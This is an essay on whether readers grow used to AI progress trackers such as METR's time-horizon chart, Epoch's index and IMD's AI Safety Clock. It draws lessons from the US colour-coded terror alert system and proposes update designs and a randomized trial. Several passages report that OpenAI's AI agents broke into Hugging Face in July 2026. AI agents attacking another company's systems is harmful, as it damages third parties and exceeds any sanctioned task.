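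Some people find AI progress figures abstract. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast about AI, struggled to grasp METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models "twice as fast". Her *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* translates the finding into events. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. Two years later it could work alone for more than 30 hours, and a year after that, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Rodriguez described the report as possibly the scariest she had ever read, but most people will see only the figure, which is a much weaker stimulus.

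Someone who saw a rising case count could skip a party that evening. A reader who sees an AI model's time horizon go from 12 hours to 17 has no such obvious response. She might retrain, move her savings or write to her representative, but none of these protects her right away. People learn to ignore what is irrelevant to them, so having nothing useful to do right away should speed up habituation. But she also isn't taking precautions that she could tire of, so if her response to the tracker weakens, the kind of fatigue people felt during lockdowns is an unlikely explanation.

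The audience also includes people who can act. AI companies have competed for the longest horizon, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, according to The Indian Express. An investor who trades on each entry has a profit motive to keep paying attention, so his attention is little evidence of how concerned he is.

### Harm that readers can see

A capability score is also less directly tied to harm than a case count. Every confirmed case was an infected person, whereas a higher score means that a system can do more, for good or ill. The Irish interviewees who had heard warnings for months without seeing anyone fall ill became less alarmed, and someone who reads of 17 records while ordinary life carries on may come to feel the same. She might reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than she feared, but the harm may not have arrived yet.

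Critics give readers some grounds for discounting AI progress charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. In OpenAI's figures, its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, although METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February. The two sets of tasks are different, and METR says its own are much cleaner than real work.

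A reader persuaded by Naam would pay less attention to the next record. This would look like habituation to anyone counting her visits to the tracker. She might be wrong to relax completely, because OpenAI's lower figures doubled in seven months.

The connection with harm became easier to see in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI offers a rare measure of how a group of people responded. The working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, rose by 77% between January and September. Growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the attack. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work.

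This shows only how people acted at the company responsible for the incident. Managers may have moved staff under pressure from governments or customers, regardless of how the researchers felt. It doesn't show whether the public became more worried or whether anyone looked at a progress tracker more often. But the researchers worked with AI every day and must have been as used to its steady improvement as anyone. This familiarity evidently didn't prevent the company from changing its priorities after a visible failure.

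The incident also shows the limits of these trackers as warnings. Neither the time horizon nor the index records attacks, so a reader who followed both closely through July would have seen no sign of it and would have been less informed about the danger than someone who watched the evening news.

### Who is looking, and how often

The best evidence about the audience for trackers comes from people who follow AI closely. The Indian Express describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, and quotes a Stanford researcher, Rishi Bommasani, who says it has reached broader audiences. Witkin cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's measure many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. These accounts show that the chart became well known, but not whether the people who know it look at it less than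 they used to or react less when they do.

Epoch AI reports that it published 38 of its short "data insights" in 2025, 2.7 times as many as in 2024. If its readers had no more time than before, each chart had to compete with more of the others. By November 2026, AI news stories were also competing with one another. In *AI #196*, an issue of a long weekly newsletter, thezvi wrote that new versions of two of OpenAI's models had been "lost in all this" amid a run of mathematical proofs by AI systems, a fall in the stock market and arguments over AI policy, and promised to cover them later. He had obviously not lost interest in AI, so his delay is an example of competition for attention, though only one person's.

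Most people hear about trackers through the news, often third-hand. For example, Newsroom America's account of METR's November update summarises an MIT Technology Review article that had summarised METR's findings. If the public responds less to AI progress over time, much of the change may come from what editors choose to publish. Gozzi and colleagues faced the same problem with the pandemic, when attention followed the news more closely than it followed infections.

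No published study appears to measure habituation to an AI tracker. Fithian, Lee, Witkin and Naam all ask whether METR's figures are right or what they mean, not how people respond after seeing them many times. Opinion polls about AI would not measure habituation either, even if they asked the same question every month through 2026, because a rise in worry in August could come from the attack on Hugging Face, from job losses or from a film, and most of the people polled would never have seen a tracker.

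Website traffic data would be more useful. If METR and Epoch keep daily visitor numbers, they could compare traffic in the days after each record-setting result. A decline from one record to the next, even for gains of the same size, would show that attention was weakening. The data could also separate returning visitors from new ones. The comparison would miss people who saw a screenshot instead of the page, and it could not show whether the visitors who stopped coming had grown used to the chart, come to doubt it, or learned the trend so well that they no longer needed to look.

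## Design choices for AI trackers and how well the evidence supports them

Publishers of AI trackers have to decide how often to update, what to put at the top of the page and whether to send alerts, but nobody has studied how readers respond to these trackers over the years. There are records of an earlier American attempt to keep the public alert to a slow-moving danger, including an official review of why it failed.

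### A warning colour that hardly changed

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House introduced a colour scale for the risk of terrorism. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to a list of changes from the Department of Homeland Security, which took over the scale, it started at yellow. Officials raised the whole country to orange five times, for 93 days in total. The national level returned to yellow for the last time on 9 January 2004 and stayed there until the department abolished the scale in April 2011, so it was yellow for about 97% of the scale's life. Later changes covered only certain industries, such as domestic flights, which went to orange in August 2006 and stayed there until the scale ended.

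People did notice the scale. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007), a study of its failure, cites 2003 polling in which 73% of respondents could name the current level, 57% thought the scale gave useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Long repetition can't explain why so few people acted, because the scale was only about a year old.

Local officials responded less as terrorism alerts recurred. Police in Phoenix worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones, and Utah raised its alert level only for the first. Shapiro and Cohen attribute the decline to vague information, costs that the federal government mostly didn't reimburse, and falling trust. A police chief who paid overtime for an alert that named no target has good reason to spend less on the next one, even if it alarms him just as much.

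The public had reason to distrust the alerts. An unnamed official told the press that the administration lowered the level in February 2003 partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought that the alerts might be political. After the London bombings of July 2005, DHS raised the level for public transport, although it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A rule it had adopted two years earlier required such information.

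In July 2009 the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, appointed a task force to review the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System. The task force concluded that the system worked reasonably well for institutions such as police forces and companies, many of which had written plans for each threat level, but informed the public poorly. It described the public's attitude as indifference at best. It found that the threat level rose more easily than it fell, and recommended that any raised level return to a baseline within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Members also wanted narrower alerts, advice people could act on, and a later explanation of what had become of each threat. They split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

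The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) covers the meeting that approved the review. It records one member saying that, unless he was wrong, New York and Washington had been at a permanent orange threat level since 2001, which undermined the level's importance. The chair replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow. Neither adviser sounded certain of the current colour.

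### Rare alerts and constant bulletins

Napolitano replaced the colours in April 2011, telling the Los Angeles Times (2011) that they had "faded in utility". The new National Terrorism Advisory System had two kinds of alert, one for credible threats with only a general time and place and one for specific, impending attacks. By December 2015 the department had issued neither. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, said the bar for issuing an alert was too high, according to WGBH's *U.S. Will Launch New National Alert System For Terrorist Threats* (2015). The department then added a third form, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. DHS promised in its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* that bulletins would make communication more flexible and timely.

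The bulletins soon became almost as constant as the colours. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* (2019) lists 11 of them between December 2015 and March 2020. Each had an expiry date, but the department issued a new one whenever the last ran out. The summary stayed the same for more than two years, across the five bulletins issued from November 2017 to July 2019.

DHS was also criticized for staying silent. It had issued a bulletin after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, although it knew of no specific credible threat. When the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026 and DHS had issued nothing by the second day, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called the silence hard to justify. Publishers who keep alerts rare should expect similar pressure, and responding with routine notices would bring back the constant signal.

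This history is good evidence of how officials behave when they run a warning system, but weak evidence about habituation, because nobody compared the public's response to the eleventh bulletin with its response to the first.

### Clocks that approach midnight

Some publishers represent the danger from AI with a symbol. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight is the point at which AI beyond human control could do significant harm. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the school sets the time by combining expert judgement with software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. A year after the launch, IMD (2025) put the clock at 20 minutes to midnight, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March 2026. It was still at 18 that September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

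Unlike the colour scale, this clock has moved often enough to make news, but it can't keep moving at the same rate. It advanced 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028, although IMD says it is not making a prediction. The older Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists set at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, shows how moves tend to get smaller near the end of such a scale. According to ITWeb, it moved only four seconds in 2026, to 85 seconds to midnight. It has also moved back eight times, so a symbolic clock can move in both directions.

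A clock also doesn't show why it moved. IMD attributed the March move to more capable models, AI agents in ordinary businesses, military uses and diverging regulation, but a reader who sees only "18 minutes" can't tell which of these changed or what would persuade IMD to turn the clock back.

### Grades for six choices

The table grades the evidence for six choices that a tracker's publisher could make. A choice has direct support if researchers have tested it on readers of an AI tracker, and support by analogy if they have tested something similar elsewhere. It is untested if the case for it rests on reasoning or on the history of one warning system. None of the six has direct support.

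| Choice | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bulletins instead of a constant feed | By analogy | Readers learn of a jump late |
| A standing archive, with rare alerts kept separate | By analogy, weak | Readers may take silence for safety |
| Trigger readings named in advance | Untested | Noisy readings set off alerts too early or too late |
| Change shown since a fixed date | Untested | The choice of date changes the impression |
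| A new form of message for a new kind of danger | By analogy, strongest of the six | Readers lose the comparison with earlier messages |
| An action for each audience | By analogy | Tiring advice, and a publisher that looks partisan |

### When to publish

A quarterly bulletin gives readers' responses time to recover and makes each reported change larger. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% in a week and 68% in a quarter. Someone who notices only changes above 10% would notice the quarterly changes but not the weekly ones. The evidence for longer gaps comes from the laboratory criteria for habituation and from a brief experiment in which people who saw a dialog box more often were less likely to notice when its message changed.

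Publishing on a schedule delays updates. Just before a new bulletin comes out, the latest published horizon could be three months old, and the current one could be 68% longer. The publisher also has to write something every quarter, even when little has happened. Repeating the last summary, as DHS did, teaches people that they can skip the next one. A one-line notice that nothing important has changed would waste less of their time.

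An AI tracker could keep every reading in an archive for specialists and alert everyone else only to exceptional ones. The closest test of this design is Ukraine's special nationwide warnings, which coincided with a stronger response to air-raid alerts but also carried real news about the danger, which could itself explain the response. Van Dijcke and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and leave open which messages could sustain the response while alerts remain frequent.

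Because of this separation, a subscriber who has heard nothing for a year can't tell whether progress is ordinary, the threshold is too high or the publisher has run out of money. An annual message confirming that the system still works, with the latest readings attached, would settle this, though it would add one more routine notice.

### What counts as news

A publisher that announces in advance which reading will trigger an alert is harder to suspect of timing the alert for effect. The colour scale lacked this protection because the directive that created it never defined a high or severe risk. Two years after the scale was introduced, DHS still had no official written protocol for telling other agencies about a change in level, according to *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

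When measurements are noisy, publishers would have to announce both the threshold for an alert and the rule for handling uncertainty, because the rule affects the date of the alert as much as the threshold does. Suppose METR had promised an alert at a time horizon of 24 hours. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. If the top of the range had to pass 24 hours, the alert would have gone out at once. If the central estimate had to pass 24 hours, the alert would have gone out four months later, assuming the horizon doubled every four months. If the bottom of the range had to pass 24 hours, the alert would have taken about nine months, assuming the same growth and a range as wide as before. METR's tasks were also too short at the time to measure 24 hours reliably.

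The task force's 15-day limit on alerts also needs adapting for AI, because a terrorist plot can collapse, but a capability that one model has shown doesn't usually go away. The end of an AI alert should mean only that people have had time to hear the news, and the archive should keep showing the new level.

Showing change since a fixed date would help people who miss small steps. Epoch's index stood at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 in August 2025 and 37 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The colour scale gave no starting date, so people who saw "elevated" could not tell what the risk had risen above.

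But the 17-point and 37-point gains are both correct, so a publisher could pick whichever suits its argument. The figure also becomes a running total, and people may grow numb to it. A monthly gain of 1.2 points adds 7% to a total of 17 but only 3% to a total of 37. Always comparing with the same month a year earlier would limit both problems. I know of no experiment that has compared these displays.

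### What the message looks like and asks for

The best evidence for any of the six choices is the randomized trial in which students stayed more cautious when app warnings looked different every time. But a tracker would do better to keep one format for routine records and save a new one for a new kind of danger, such as the first attack by AI agents on another company's systems. If the format changed with every record, readers would learn that a new design doesn't signal a new danger.

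Even a warning level that has never been used before may get little press coverage. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot against airliners, DHS raised its colour-coded alert to red for flights from the United Kingdom, the only time it ever used that level. Shapiro and Cohen found that over the next five days, New York City's five main newspapers ran 24 stories containing both "terror" and "alert", but only six mentioned the colours. Reporters concentrated on the plot and the new limits on what passengers could carry in hand luggage.

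When an AI tracker changes colour, it should tell people what to do. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) colour-coded terrorism alerts with DEFCON, the US military's alert scale, in which each level requires units to carry out particular procedures. France attached set measures to each level of its own terrorism plan, whereas DHS's advice to businesses in May 2003 included considering telephone caller ID. Evidence from Chinese cities is more encouraging, as residents changed their shopping when they could look up live pollution readings and had an obvious way to avoid bad air.

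An AI tracker would have to recommend different actions to different audiences. If a reading on cyberattacks passed its trigger, a hospital's IT manager could install security updates within a day instead of a week, and a legislative committee could call the developer to give evidence. Most households would need to do nothing, and the publisher should tell them so. DHS and IMD both ask for "vigilance", which nobody can finish doing. Burdensome advice brings back the fatigue people felt with pandemic rules, and each recommendation makes it harder for a publisher to present itself as a neutral source of measurements.

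### Advocacy or calibration

Someone could object that these techniques are advocacy because they keep people worried. The colour scale gives this objection some support. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of three points after increases in the alert level, so the officials who controlled the warnings stood to gain from them. IMD says it aims to "raise awareness, not alarm", but a clock that counts down to midnight is an odd way to do that.

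Much of the evidence above also measures how strongly people react. A publisher who copied the yes-or-no record of whether lakes froze might raise concern without improving judgement. The app warnings are better evidence about judgement because the rules of that experiment made rejecting the risky apps the right choice.

Weaker reactions to warnings can be an improvement. In a thesis on American terrorism warnings, Grossman (2015) describes the view of political scientist John Mueller, who thinks that politicians exaggerate terrorism and that frequent false warnings are useful because they reduce the public's fear. Grossman replies that agencies lose credibility when they issue false warnings. If Mueller is right that the danger is exaggerated, though, the public's later, weaker response fit the threat better than its first one. A tracker's publisher can show good faith by committing in advance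 to announce that the danger has fallen if specified readings occur, and by giving that announcement the same prominence as an alert.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adapt slowly however fast the models improve. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complicated parts of professional work, so benchmarks overstate practical effects. On this view, it is rational to stop worrying about each new benchmark record.

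Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against alarm about the economy than about attacks. They see the risks as coming mainly from the deployment of AI, but a group of agents can break into a company without waiting for other firms to reorganise their work. They also tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Trackers could help by reporting hours of use and confirmed incidents beside capability scores. If scores rose for years while use and incidents barely changed, fading alarm would look justified.

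Another objection is that the public's reaction hardly matters because trackers work through a few professional readers. The task force's favourable view of how institutions used the colour scale supports this, as does Shapiro and Cohen's finding that the scale gave officials a common language for warnings. Written procedures can also keep working after interest fades, since an engineer who must run extra tests when a score passes a threshold will run them even if the chart bores her.

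But institutions lost interest too. New Jersey's leaders had threatened to close the state's borders if the level went to red, but the state's security progress report for 2004–05 mentioned the scale only once, in passing. Professionals also see trackers far more often than anyone else, so they are the most exposed if repetition weakens responses. Publishers could reasonably design mainly for professionals, provided that they test how professionals' responses change over time.

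### A trial of weekly and quarterly updates

A publisher could compare weekly and quarterly updates at modest cost by recruiting subscribers and randomly assigning half to each schedule for a year. Each quarterly email would contain the same readings as the previous 13 weekly ones, and everyone could use the same archive. This experiment would be simpler than the long one described earlier because it would show only which schedule leaves readers better calibrated, without isolating habituation from other causes.

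The outcome has to reward good judgement, not high concern. At the end of the year everyone would read the same eight short updates, invented for the purpose, and rate their concern about each from 0 to 10. Some would be serious, some trivial and some good news, such as a correction that lowered an alarming score. A panel of experts with different views of AI risk would already have rated how serious each one was. Each participant's score is the slope

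b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the panel's rating of an update, y is the participant's concern about it, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Someone who answers 9 every time scores zero, and so does someone who answers 1 every time. Someone whose concern rises by half a point for each point on the panel's scale scores 0.5. The panel may misjudge some updates, but both groups face the same panel.

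The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that does. For d = 0.2 this gives 392 people per group. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen member of the better group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other about 56% of the time. If 40% drop out before the test, the publisher must recruit about 650 per group. A difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people, so a trial of this size that found nothing would not rule out a small effect.

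As in the longer experiment, the analysis has to include people who stop reading, so the researchers should pay everyone to take the final test, including those who unsubscribed. People who ignore their emails will reduce the average difference between groups. If the schedule had an effect of 0.2 on readers and none on the third of participants who never opened a message, the average effect would be 0.13, and the trial would need about 880 people per group at the final test.

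Test updates on a screen also can't show whether someone would act on a real one. The researchers could add a practical measure by asking participants, on a few random days, about the latest major change in the readings. The quarterly group will probably know less on most of those days. If that group also judges the test updates better, the publisher will have to choose between telling readers about a change early and helping them judge whether it matters. The right choice may differ for a hospital's IT manager and a legislator.
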